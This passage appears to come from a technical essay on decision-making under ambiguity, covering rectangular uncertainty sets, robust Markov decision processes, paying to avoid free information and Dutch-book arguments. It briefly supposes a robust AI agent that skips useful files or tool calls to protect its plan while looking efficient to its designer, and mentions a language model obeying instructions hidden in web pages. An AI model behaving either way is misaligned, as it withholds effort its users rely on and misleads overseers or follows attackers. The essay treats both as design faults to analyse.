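In 2003 Epstein and Schneider proved a theorem linking rectangularity to dynamic consistency, which Grünwald and Halpern report as follows. Suppose that every distribution in a rectangular set gives each possible observation a positive probability, and that an agent conditions the whole set on what it observes and applies the minimax rule. Its preferences are then dynamically consistent for every loss function, meaning that if it would prefer one decision rule to another whatever it observed, it also prefers that rule in advance. Conversely, if an agent's preferences are dynamically consistent, a rectangular set can represent its uncertainty and the minimax rule can describe its choices.

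The words "every loss function" matter because a set that isn't rectangular may cause no trouble in a particular decision. The agent with the fixed-bias set would keep the bet throughout if the sure payment were 0.35 and swap at the start if it were 0.49. Only payments between 0.40 and 0.48 produce a reversal. Rectangularity also depends on what the agent will observe, and an agent who never sees the first toss has no reason to change the plan.

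Grünwald and Halpern study a related property, time consistency, which holds when a decision rule is optimal before an observation if and only if it is optimal afterwards. Time consistency concerns only the best rule, while dynamic consistency concerns the whole ranking of rules. Neither implies the other in general, but a rectangular set guarantees both if every observation has a positive probability.

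*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) gives a reason to enlarge a set that isn't rectangular, which the theorem does not. In its model, a board of experts, each with a different probability distribution, advises a decision maker. The decision maker adopts a policy if all the experts prefer it, and otherwise judges each policy by the expert most pessimistic about it. To stop this rule's choices from reversing when news arrives, the paper adds imaginary experts to the board. The enlarged board must agree with the original one about the likelihood of each piece of news and about how to rank policies once the news is in, and every original expert keeps a veto. Bastianello, Faro and Santos prove that adding as many experts as these conditions allow gives exactly the rectangular hull.

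In the coin example, if each expert believes in one fixed bias between 0.4 and 0.6, they all value the bet at more than 0.45. But one of the imaginary experts, who thinks that whichever side lands first becomes more likely to land again, values it at 0.40 and vetoes it. The board therefore rejects an option that every real member supports. Bastianello and colleagues accept that a larger board will agree less often, and say that this suits a decision maker who is averse to uncertainty and regret. Their defence of the hull is thus normative, and gives little reason to use it to someone who only wants a high payoff from the coin.

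### Robust Markov decision processes

Engineers usually encounter rectangularity in a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. In each period the agent is in state $s$, takes an action $a$, and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$, earning a reward $r(s,a,s')$. A policy $\pi$ chooses the actions and may depend on the full history, but a stationary policy depends only on the current state. The return $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected total reward, with the reward in period $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

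The robust version replaces $P$ with a set $\mathcal P$ of possible transition probabilities. As Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out the problem, the agent solves

$$\sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal P} R(\pi,P),$$

where an imaginary adversary picks $P$ once, before the first period. The set is state-wise rectangular if the adversary's choice of transitions out of one state places no limit on its choice for any other state. It is state-action rectangular if the choices are also separate for each action within a state.

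For a state-wise rectangular set that is also convex and compact (closed and bounded), the robust Bellman equation gives the solution:

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal P_s}\ \sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\,].$$

Here $v(s)$ is the best worst-case return from state $s$, and $\mathcal P_s$ contains the possible transitions out of that state. An algorithm can start from any guess for $v$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. If the set is state-action rectangular, the algorithm can score each action separately and pick the best one. If the set is only state-wise rectangular, the best policy may have to randomise among actions, as the guard did between two channels.

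The coin fits this model, with states for the start, "heads seen" and "tails seen". Ignoring discounting, the equation gives each of the last two states a value of $\max\{0.45,\,0.40\}=0.45$, so the start also has a value of 0.45. But always keeping the bet guarantees 0.48. The equation gives a lower value because it takes a separate minimum in each state, which allows a different coin in each. Grand-Clément points out that the calculation depends only on the state-wise rectangular hull of $\mathcal P$. An engineer who specifies a fixed-bias set and runs this algorithm therefore solves the problem for the hull, perhaps without noticing.

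You can test whether the set is state-wise rectangular by combining any two of its members, copying the transitions out of some states from the first and the rest from the second. If the result can fall outside the set, the set isn't state-wise rectangular.

### What is lost without rectangularity

With a convex, compact and state-wise rectangular set, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, even compared with policies that use the whole history. One of Grand-Clément's examples shows why convexity matters. An agent repeatedly presses one of two buttons. One button leads to a room that pays 1 and the other to a room that pays nothing, and the agent then returns to the buttons. Nobody knows which button is the good one, but it never changes.

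With $\gamma=0.9$, the best stationary policy presses each button half the time and guarantees a return of 2.37. A policy with a memory can press one at random, learn from the result which button works, and press that one from then on, which guarantees 4.29. The set in this example is state-wise rectangular but not convex, because it contains only two machines. Making it convex adds a machine in which each button works half the time. On that machine there is nothing to learn, so the best guarantee falls to 2.37 and the stationary policy becomes optimal. The guarantee is also 2.37 if the adversary may swap the buttons in every period.

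Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors in which a traveller moves between $n$ cities joined by one-way roads and earns a reward of 1 for each period spent in the home city. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities on the roads into each city must also add up to one, which links the choices made in different cities. The adversary does best if it can send the traveller through every other city once before returning home, which reduces the return to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. Deciding whether it can do this means deciding whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known hard problem.

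Grand-Clément also proves that rectangularity is the weakest condition that always avoids these difficulties. For a convex and compact set, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor if and only if the set is state-wise rectangular. The equation requires a single member of the set that is worst in every state at once, and only a rectangular set has such a member whatever the rewards. In a second theorem, Grand-Clément proves that, with at least two states and two actions, a convex and compact set must be state-wise rectangular to allow, for all rewards and discount factors, a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution.

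Both theorems require success on every problem, so a user with one particular reward function may not need rectangularity. For example, some non-rectangular sets remain tractable if rewards don't depend on the next state.

### What the larger set costs

Because the hull contains the original set, the worst-case return over the hull is still a lower bound on the return for every member of the original set. The bound is also easy to compute, which gives an engineer an instrumental reason to use it, but it may be far too low.

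Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare a ball of transition probabilities, which limits the total error across all states, with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. They liken them to a sphere inside a cube. A circle fills 79% of the square around it, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only 0.25% of its cube. They prove that the ball's share of the rectangular set also shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. Most of the added volume lies near the corners, where the estimates for many states are badly wrong at once, which they consider very unlikely.

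Comparing volumes overstates how much more pessimistic the cube is than the ball, because volume measures how many models a set contains and not how much each one reduces the return. If the return falls in proportion to each of $n$ errors, at the same rate for all of them, the worst corner of the cube reduces it by $\sqrt n$ times as much as the worst point of the ball. The reduction is still much larger, at about 3 times as much for 10 errors and 10 times as much for 100.

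Hansen and Sargent, who use relative entropy to measure departures from a model, object that rectangular enlargement can undo an entropy limit altogether. Suppose a coin is tossed ten times, the reference model is a fair coin, and the set contains every distribution over the ten results within a relative entropy of 0.03. The opponent can make the sixth toss certain to land heads after one particular run of five results by changing the model only in that case, which has a probability of 1/32. This change has a relative entropy of $\ln 2/32\approx0.022$, which is within the limit. The same change is possible after any other run of five, but making all these changes together would exceed the limit. The hull allows them together because it contains every combination of one-step probabilities, so the opponent can dictate every result from the sixth toss on. Dictating those five tosses requires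 a relative entropy of $5\ln2\approx3.5$, more than 100 times the original limit. A bet that pays 1 if the tenth toss lands tails has a worst-case value of about 0.38 in the original set and 0 in the hull.

A user can avoid this by charging for entropy instead of capping it. Take Hansen and Sargent's criterion with a price $\lambda$ and a single reference model $q$, and let $V_h$ be the value it gives an act after a history $h$, using the probabilities that $q$ gives once $h$ has happened. Then

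$$-\lambda\ln\mathbb E_q\big[e^{-V_h/\lambda}\big]=-\lambda\ln\mathbb E_q\big[e^{-u/\lambda}\big],$$

so working backwards gives the same value as planning in advance. The user stays consistent without a rectangular set, provided that $\lambda$ stays the same throughout.

### Algorithms for sets that aren't rectangular

Recent work tries to avoid enlargement by solving the original problem. Kumar and colleagues argue that the usual hardness proof, which relies on many separate linear constraints, doesn't apply to a single ball around the estimated transition probabilities $\hat P$. Their method treats the ball as a union of state-action rectangular sets. Each of these sets divides the total error budget among the state-action pairs in a different way, and $b$ denotes the resulting list of budgets. For a fixed division, the worst transition probabilities have the form

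$$P=\hat P-b\,k^{\top},$$

where $k$ is a pattern of shifts among the next states. The adversary thus shifts probability in the same pattern everywhere and varies only the amount. The search is reduced to $b$ and $k$, and in experiments it did much better than brute force. It finds the worst case for a given policy, and it assumes a ball small enough that no probability becomes negative.

To improve the policy as well, an engineer can use a policy gradient method, which repeatedly makes a small change to the policy that raises its return under the current worst case. Kumar and colleagues cite a guarantee for this approach that covers sets of any shape. The number of steps grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error, so halving the error can take 16 times as many steps. The guarantee also assumes that a separate procedure finds the worst case at each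 step, which is hard in general. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026) report in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* that another recent method has guarantees for non-rectangular sets, but with an extra factor in the convergence rate.

These methods reduce excess caution, but they don't make a system consistent if it solves the problem again partway through. Kumar and colleagues look for the stationary policy with the best guarantee at the start. A system that conditioned its set halfway through and then solved the problem again could still abandon that policy. In the button example, a search limited to stationary policies would also miss the policy with a memory.

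### Tractability or rationality?

Engineers' own explanations suggest that they adopt rectangularity mainly to make problems solvable. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) assume a decision maker who is "risk neutral but ambiguity averse". But they say research has concentrated on rectangular sets because the general problem is computationally hard and may require policies that depend on history. They don't give dynamic consistency as a reason. With rectangular sets, however, their algorithms often solve a robust problem only a logarithmic factor more slowly than an ordinary one.

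Engineers also prefer to relax rectangularity when they can. Ho and colleagues prefer state-wise to state-action rectangularity because it restrains the adversary and typically leads to better performance. Kumar and colleagues want to give up both. Someone who had chosen rectangular sets for consistency would have little reason to give them up. The consistency of most robust policies therefore looks like a by-product of the search for a fast algorithm, and we can infer little from it about their users' attitude to ambiguity.

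A better reason for some users is that the hull describes their situation. Grand-Clément shows that the original set and its state-wise hull lead to the same guarantee if the adversary can choose new transition probabilities in every period after seeing the current state. A clerk whose forgers watch who is on duty faces something like this, and a hospital whose patients change from year to year in ways it can't predict may too. For them, the bias really could change between tosses, so the hull's lower value for the bet is a fair assessment.

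### Committing to a policy in advance

If the coin's bias is fixed, the agent can store the plan of keeping the bet and follow it without re-solving the problem. This guarantees an expected payoff of 0.48, while an agent who re-solves gets 0.45. Like the doctor's plan for the drug, the stored plan does better under every distribution in the set, so it is the better choice whatever the user's attitude to ambiguity. A committed system can still learn, because an engineer can store the rule "press the button that worked" before anyone presses a button.

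But the designer must commit to the right plan. The robust Bellman equation gives a policy that swaps the bet at once, so a designer who commits to its solution gets a policy worth 0.45. Finding the better plan means solving the original problem, which may be hard, and the solution may depend on long histories. The plan also covers only what the designer foresaw, so if the agent learns that someone replaced the coin after the first toss, it should plan again.

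Even a correct commitment can have a cost. Suppose the agent may swap only if the first toss lands heads.

| Plan | Expected payoff if p = 0.4 | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the bet | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Swap after heads | 0.42 | 0.475 | 0.51 |

Keeping the bet still has the better guarantee before the first toss, and an agent who re-solves after heads still wants to swap. But now swapping is the better plan if $p$ is above 0.55. A user who considers every bias in the range equally likely would keep the bet after heads anyway, since it is then worth about 0.49, so they don't need to commit. A user who thinks $p$ is probably close to 0.6 would do worse by committing. Someone who can't say how likely the different biases are has to explain why a guarantee calculated before the first toss should still determine their choice after heads, when part of that guarantee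 came from what would have happened after tails.

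## Check whether a robust learner would refuse free information

An agent can also protect a plan by refusing information. The agent with the coin swaps a bet worth at least 0.48 for a sure 0.45 only if it sees the first toss. If it uses sophisticated choice, which means taking its own later preferences as given and working backwards from them, it would pay up to 0.03 to keep the first toss hidden, even though watching is free.

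### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who maximises expected utility never has a reason to make such a payment. Suppose a person with a single distribution $P$ must choose an act $a$, and may first learn which of the events $E_1,\dots,E_t$ has happened. The expected utilities of choosing now and of learning first are

$$\max_a\sum_k P(E_k)\,\mathbb{E}_P[u(a)\mid E_k]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_k P(E_k)\max_a\mathbb{E}_P[u(a)\mid E_k].$$

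Let $a^*$ be the best act without the evidence. Whichever $E_k$ happens, the best act given $E_k$ is at least as good as $a^*$, so the second value, averaged over the events, is at least as high as the first. It is strictly higher if some event with positive probability makes another act better than $a^*$.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the theorem with two urns, X with ten black marbles and Y with ten white ones. A fair coin decides which urn a marble comes from, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Without further information, the bet has an expected value of 1. Someone who first learns which urn was chosen will bet only if it is X, so their expected value is $0.5\times3+0.5\times0=1.5$. They may learn that the urn is Y and win nothing, but the theorem concerns the expected value before they learn which urn it is.

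The proof assumes that the person has one distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule, and expects to choose by the same standard afterwards. It also assumes that the evidence is free, so looking doesn't change the available acts or their value. Reading the last page of a detective novel isn't free in this sense, because it spoils the book. Looking must also not change the probabilities of the events, but it may if an opponent can see who looks.

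### Paying 10/3 not to look

Al-Najjar and Weinstein use Ellsberg's urn, with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow, to show how the theorem fails for maxmin preferences. An agent bets on black or red, and wins 10 if the ball drawn is either that colour or yellow. It can choose its colour immediately, or first learn whether the ball is yellow.

If the agent doesn't check whether the ball is yellow, it bets on red. This is the act f4, which is worth 20/3 whatever the urn contains. If it checks and the ball isn't yellow, prior-by-prior updating leads it to bet on black. Checking therefore turns f4 into f3, whose worst-case value is 10/3, so the agent would pay up to 10/3 not to check.

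Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who preferred not to see the available data should be embarrassed. They find the preference especially odd here, since the usual argument for modelling ambiguity is that people lack reliable information. The example supports their view, because paying not to look makes the agent worse off on average for almost every urn it considers possible. If the agent pays 3 not to look, its expected payoff is 3.67. Looking and betting on black would have given it an expected $10-R/12$, where $R$ is the number of red balls, which is more than 3.67 unless $R$ exceeds 76.

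Other models of ambiguity aversion produce smaller payments. In the smooth model with equal weight on "all 80 are red" and "all 80 are yellow" and the square root as its concave function, an agent that reweights the two cases by Bayes' rule after hearing "not yellow" also switches to black. But it would pay only about 0.45 to avoid looking, because it values f3 almost as highly as f4.

An agent that replaces its set with the rectangular hull would not pay to avoid the information. The hull includes the possibility that the ball is never yellow and always black, which reduces the worst-case value of f4 to zero. The agent therefore chooses f3 from the start, and the information doesn't change its choice. It accepts the information only because it has already given up f4, which had the better guarantee under the original set.

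### Is the agent paying for ignorance or for commitment?

Siniscalchi replies that this example doesn't show a dislike of information. Looking gives the agent information, but it also leaves the decision to the agent's later preferences. To isolate the effect of the information, we have to let the agent commit to a plan before looking. Looking then only adds to the plans it can choose from, because it can still commit to a plan that ignores what it learns. With commitment, information never has negative value for an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive.

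In the example, the news is worth nothing to an agent that can commit, because the same two acts are available with or without it. Siniscalchi therefore adds a variant in which the news is useful. One ticket pays 10 if the ball is black or yellow, and another pays 10 only if it is red. An agent that can commit would want to learn whether the ball is yellow, then take the first ticket if it is and the second if it isn't. That plan pays on both red and yellow, which no single ticket does.

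| Worst-case value | Original problem | Variant with two tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Without looking | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Looking, with commitment | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Looking, without commitment | 3.33 | 3.33 |

In the variant, the information is worth 3.33, the same as the lost commitment, so the agent is indifferent between looking and not looking. Siniscalchi gives another example in which the information is worth more than the lost commitment.

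Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated such a defence. They accept that a player in a game may want to commit, because this can change what an opponent does, and that a smoker may flush away the cigarettes, because the craving has a physical cause that no argument will remove. But a model of ambiguity, they say, is something a person constructs to think clearly and can revise when it gives bad results. Siniscalchi answers that if someone has reflected and still wants to switch to black, that wish is as real as a craving, and planning around it is sensible.

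Siniscalchi has shown that the agent doesn't object to knowing things. This fully answers the charge of "information aversion", but it doesn't explain the loss of 10/3. Al-Najjar and Weinstein have shown that the agent incurs this loss only because of the rule it uses to choose later. Whether a person should change that rule may be a matter of taste, but an engineer can change it in software, so a system that accepts this loss to stay ignorant when it could have stored its plan has a design fault.

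### A committee that votes for ignorance

Philosophers reached the same problem by studying imprecise beliefs, which they represent with sets of distributions. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008), Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld examined decision problems in which someone with such beliefs may pay to avoid free evidence. Bradley and Steele give a simple example. Two urns again hold ten marbles each, but now the agent knows only that they hold ten black and ten white marbles between them. Before the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1. Afterwards, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1. This widening is called dilation. A maxmin agent then refuses the bet and gets 0, so beforehand it would pay anything less than 1 not to learn which urn was picked.

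Bradley and Steele explain this by treating the agent as a committee whose members each hold one of the distributions. By Good's theorem, no member would lose by learning if that member alone made the later choice. For example, the member who is sure that all the black marbles are in X would expect 1.5 instead of 1. But the committee decides together, and every member can foresee that it will refuse the bet whichever urn the coin picks, so they all vote to pay. Unlike in Ellsberg's urn, paying is better here under every distribution in the set, provided that nobody can change how the committee decides later.

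Bradley and Steele want to keep imprecise beliefs without requiring people to pay for ignorance. They recommend a more permissive rule, which rejects an option only if another has higher expected utility under every distribution. Under this rule, an agent who learns the urn may either bet or not. The member who thinks the black marbles are in X can't predict which the agent will do, and so values learning at −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on whether the agent bets after each result. Since this range extends above 1, paying for ignorance doesn't beat learning.

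Bradley and Steele prove that this holds in general. For each distribution, one possible outcome of learning is that the agent later makes the choices that are best under that distribution. Good's theorem implies that this outcome is at least as good as not learning, so learning is always permissible. Paying to avoid evidence may be permissible too, and they think no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs can forbid it in every case. So they weaken the usual principle to require only that avoiding free evidence is never the sole permissible choice.

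This is a reasonable standard for judging people, but it doesn't determine which of the permissible options a machine should pick. How the machine picks affects the value of learning. If it breaks ties by the worst case, it will refuse the bet after learning the urn, and once the designers take that into account, learning is worth 0 again.

### Do people avoid information?

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, tested 115 people with an urn of 21 balls. Five balls were green and numbered 1, and five were blue and numbered 2. The other eleven were either green and numbered 3 or blue and numbered 4, in a proportion the participants didn't know. Each participant made three choices:

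1. Bet on a low number (1 or 2) or a high number (3 or 4), with a prize of 10 euros for winning and 4 for losing. The chances are known, at 10/21 and 11/21.
2. Make the same choice for a ball from a second urn with the same description, after the organisers have announced the ball's colour. Both prizes are 0.50 euros higher. The chances are now unknown. If the ball is green, for instance, the chance of a high number is anywhere from 0 to 11/16.
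3. Decide which of these two bets to keep.

In the third choice, 71 of the 115 participants (62%) kept the bet on the ball of unknown colour and gave up the extra 0.50 euros. Of the 39 participants classified as ambiguity-averse from their answers to separate questions about the urn, 77% gave up the money. The other participants gave it up less often, as theories of ambiguity aversion predict, and the difference was statistically significant.

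But the link is only part of the explanation, because 37 of the 68 ambiguity-neutral participants also gave up the money. A wish to protect a plan doesn't explain much of the result either. Of the 71 participants who gave up the money, 43 had bet on the same kind of number both times, so knowing the colour hadn't changed their choice. Participants also weren't refusing information in the usual sense, since they already knew the second ball's colour when they chose. They were showing which bet they preferred, and a person might dislike a bet with unclear odds without being willing to pay to avoid hearing a fact. *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion* (Pasichnichenko and Kops, 2023), a later article by the same researchers, again found that information can have a negative value, and that avoidance of complexity can't account for the result.

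Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, asked more directly what people would pay. Participants could win 20 dollars by naming the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then told them the ball's colour, but a chip drawn from a bag of unknown composition determined whether the message was true or false. If the chance of a true message could be anything from 20% to 80%, then so could the chance of winning after either message. A risk-neutral maxmin bettor should then value the bet at 4 dollars instead of 10, and should pay to avoid the message.

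Ambiguity-averse participants did neither. The median change in value was zero, and they typically valued the message at zero too. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that people may follow the plan they made before the message, or decide not to process it. The two sets of results are compatible, because Pasichnichenko and Kops also report that information of ambiguous reliability doesn't reproduce their effect. People seem able to disregard a message they have no reason to trust, but less able to disregard a true fact that makes their odds unclear.

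### An input whose meaning is unknown

Neither experiment tested a learning system, but we can calculate what one would do with the new blood test from the drug example, where two thirds of patients respond to the drug and nobody knows how the test result relates to the response. *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) relates the value of a signal to people's attitude to ambiguity when they know only partly how the signal is generated. For a learning system, the value also depends on when the system solves its worst-case problem.

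If a learner chooses its decision rule before seeing a test result, making that result freely available can't raise the lowest worst-case loss, because the learner can still choose any rule that ignores it. This is the worst-case counterpart of Good's theorem, and it holds for any ambiguity set as long as adding the test result doesn't change the set of distributions over everything else.

Designers can break that condition without noticing. Van Parys and colleagues' finite-sample bound on the chance of disappointment, $(n+1)^d e^{-rn}$, grows with $d$, the number of types of case. Suppose the firm tests 1,000 of the cheap supplier's parts, finds 20% defective, and chooses the radius $r$ that makes the bound 5%. With two types, defective and sound, the worst defect rate in the ball is 28.0%. If the firm also records whether each part came from the day or the night shift, there are four types,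 the radius nearly doubles, and the worst rate rises to 31.0%. Recording a fact that may be irrelevant therefore raises the forecast cost from 2.80 to 3.10 per part. The firm can avoid this by leaving the shift out when it draws the ball.

A system that re-solves after each input has no such protection. In the drug example, seeing the result raises its expected loss from 1/3 to 1/2. If it could plan ahead and choose its own inputs, it would accept up to 1/6 in added loss per patient to avoid the test. An agent that can decide which files to open or which tools to call might therefore skip a useful source, and a designer who saw only the skipped call could think the agent was saving time.

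The designer who decides what information the system gets faces a different choice. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that when a set of distributions represents the uncertainty, ignoring information can be better, even if it is relevant to the prediction. If the system will re-solve after seeing the test result, hiding the result does keep the loss at 1/3. But the test may predict response well. Suppose that a third of patients have a result of 0 and 20% of them respond, while 90% of the other patients respond. The expected numbers of errors over 900 patients are then as follows.

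| What the hospital does | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| Shows the result to a system that re-solves without knowing the link | 450 |
| Hides the result | 300 |
| Studies the link first, then uses the result | 120 |

Hiding the result makes sense only if the hospital can't change the system's choice rule. If it can, a fixed rule does equally well and still lets the hospital record the results and learn what they mean. Even a rough study could remove the conflict by establishing that at least 60% of patients with each result respond. The re-solving system would then predict a response for everyone, as the original plan does.

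Some reasons for withholding information have nothing to do with ambiguity. A language model that obeys instructions hidden in a web page isn't updating by Bayes' rule, so Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that reading the page is harmless. A designer who keeps the model away from untrusted pages can justify this by its results.

### Buying labels and measurements

Data usually cost money, and a worst-case objective can then lead a learner to buy too little. The firm in the earlier example pays 2.50 extra per part for the reliable supplier because its ambiguity set includes defect rates of up to 30.9%. Suppose it can buy more tests before signing the contract. If the true rate is 30.9%, the tests will at best confirm that the reliable supplier is the better choice, and the firm will pay the extra 2.50 per part plus the price of the tests. More testing therefore can't improve the guarantee,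 so it has no value under the worst-case objective.

Yet the tests could be well worth their price. If the firm sets the radius to $3/n$ and the share of defective parts in the sample stays at 20%, the worst rate in the ball falls below 25% after about 430 tests. The firm would then switch to the cheap supplier and, if the true rate is 20%, save 0.50 per part. Worst-case reasoning still gives the firm no reason to collect these data, even though its method would make good use of them.

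The same difficulty affects active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples people will label. Suppose the learner scores each query by how much the least helpful label would reduce its worst-case loss. If one label would leave that loss unchanged, the query scores zero, even if the other label is far more likely and would be very informative.

Judging by regret avoids the worst of this. Take Manski's choice between a treatment that cures half of all patients and a new one with an unknown cure rate $c$. With no data, a doctor who minimises the maximum regret gives each treatment half the time, which risks a shortfall of 25 percentage points. Now let this doctor try the new treatment on one patient and adopt it only if that patient recovers. The chance of adopting it is $c$, so the expected shortfall is

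$$(1-c)(c-\tfrac12)\ \text{ if } c>\tfrac12,\qquad c(\tfrac12-c)\ \text{ if } c<\tfrac12.$$

Neither expression exceeds 1/16, so a single patient reduces the maximum regret from 25 points to about 6. A team that uses a worst-case loss to choose its model can still use regret, or an average over its own beliefs, to decide how much data to buy. If the team declines cheap data because the guarantee would stay the same, even though it expects the data to improve its results, it needs either an outside reason for caring only about the guarantee or a normative defence of ambiguity aversion.

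## Check whether a robust learner can be led into a certain loss

A learner that declines cheap data only misses a chance to do better. Critics of ambiguity aversion also make the more serious charge that a trader who knows no more than an ambiguity-averse agent could take money from it at no risk. The classic method is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together lose money in every state.

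### Two prices instead of one

Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that rational degrees of belief are probabilities. He assumed that a person has one fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and is willing both to buy and to sell at that price. If someone's fair prices are 0.60 for a rain ticket and 0.60 for a no-rain ticket, a trader can sell that person both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so the buyer loses 0.20 whatever the weather. If the prices add up to less than 1, the trader buys both tickets instead. A person avoids every such loss only if their prices satisfy the rules of probability.

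The argument depends on the assumption that anyone who won't buy a bet at a given price will sell it at that price. *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley, 2012) shows how this assumption can lead an agent that dislikes unknown odds into a certain loss. An urn holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. The agent won't pay anything for a ticket on yellow or on blue, since there may be no marbles of that colour. The assumption then obliges it to bet against both colours at almost any price. A trader sells it tickets against yellow and against blue for 0.90 each, and a ticket against red for 0.60. Whichever colour is drawn, two of the three tickets pay 1 each, so the agent spends 2.40 and gets back 2.

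Bradley rejects the assumption. An agent that refuses to bet on yellow because it has little evidence about yellow has no reason to bet against it either. A maxmin agent behaves this way. It pays at most the lowest expected payoff across its set of probability distributions and sells for at least the highest. Suppose Ellsberg's urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion, and a ticket pays 1 if a red ball is drawn. The agent would take the ticket only if it were free, and would sell one only for 2/3 or more.

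In one-off betting, an agent can't be led into a certain loss if it accepts a bet only when the expected value is at least zero under every distribution in its set. Under any one of those distributions, each bet it accepts has an expected value of at least zero, so the total does too. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose in every state, so its total expected value is negative under every distribution. The agent must therefore refuse at least one of the bets.

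C. A. B. Smith separated buying prices from selling prices in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a full theory on the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives the condition for an agent's highest buying prices $\underline E$ to be coherent. For all gambles $f$ and $g$ and every $\lambda>0$,

$$\underline E(f)\ge\min f,\qquad \underline E(f+g)\ge\underline E(f)+\underline E(g),\qquad \underline E(\lambda f)=\lambda\,\underline E(f).$$

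De Finetti's version has an equals sign in the middle condition. The weaker inequality allows for hedging. In Ellsberg's urn, the agent pays nothing for a ticket on red or yellow alone, but up to 2/3 for the two together. Buying prices are coherent in this sense if and only if they are the lowest expected values over some set of distributions, which are the prices a maxmin agent pays.

The protection disappears if a market's rules force the agent to take one side of every bet. Suppose an election has three candidates, and the agent's set contains every distribution that gives none of them more than a 50% chance. A trader names a price of 0.26 for a ticket that pays 1 if the first candidate wins. In the worst case, buying has an expected loss of 0.26 and selling an expected loss of 0.24, so the agent sells. If it judges each ticket alone, it also sells the other two at that price. It collects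 0.78 and must pay 1 on the winning ticket, so it loses 0.22 whoever wins.

### Elga's two bets

Refusing bets keeps an agent safe but can also cost it money. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) reversed the Dutch book by considering two bets that together guarantee a gain of 5. Bet A loses 10 if some proposition $H$ is true and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 if $H$ is true and loses 10 otherwise. The agent knows that B will follow A, learns nothing about $H$ in between and cares only about money.

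If $p$ is the probability of $H$, the expected values are $15-25p$ for A and $25p-10$ for B. Someone with a single value for $p$ takes A if $p$ is below 0.6 and B if $p$ is above 0.4, so they always take at least one. If $p$ instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the worst case is $-5$ for A and $-7.5$ for B. A maxmin agent that judges each bet alone therefore rejects both and forgoes the certain gain of 5 from taking both. Elga's main premise is that no perfectly rational agent would reject both.

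But a maxmin agent that foresees both offers can work backwards from the second. Its worst-case values are as follows.

| | Accept B | Reject B | Choice when B comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After accepting A | 5 | −5 | Accept |
| After rejecting A | −7.5 | 0 | Reject |

Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and rejecting it leads to 0, so the agent accepts both bets. Elga had listed Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule among those that allow a person to reject both. Several philosophers made the backward-induction reply, including Jake Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that the argument fails against maxmin, and objects instead that maxmin can require an agent to pay to avoid information.

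Mahtani (2016) argues in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that this reply assumes too much self-knowledge. Someone with no precise opinion about rain on a distant New Year's Day might take a ticket at 0.45 on a whim, but could just as easily have refused it. People who can't predict their answer to bet B can't reason backwards from it. This is a fair point about people, but a program that applies maxmin to a stored set of distributions will give the same answer every time. The objection does apply to a system that breaks ties at random or draws a fresh sample of simulators before each decision.

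Other defenders of imprecise probabilities change the choice rule, and Elga has an answer to each of them.

- Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may reject both bets. Elga admits to having no further argument here and asks readers to picture someone who does it.
- An agent could bet as if $p$ were the midpoint of its range, 0.45. Elga replies that evidence too vague to fix a probability can't fix an exact price either. The errata add a point by Sarah Moss, that people who follow this rule may not bet like anyone with a single probability. The election example shows this, since the three midpoints add up to only 0.75.
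- Rejecting A could narrow the range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that the agent then accepts B. Elga objects that a choice is not evidence. Putting on a raincoat shouldn't make anyone more confident of rain.
- The agent could form a plan when it rejects A, or judge whole sequences of choices. Elga compares someone who has just rejected A with someone who was only ever offered B. Both face the same payoffs with the same beliefs, so Elga thinks that rationality can't require B of one and not of the other.

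The last answer is the most relevant to machines, but it is weaker for them than for people. Elga asks why a person who cares only about money should mind breaking a plan. An engineer can store the plan "accept both" in a program because the plan earns 5, while a program without it may earn nothing.

### Paying for a plan and then dropping it

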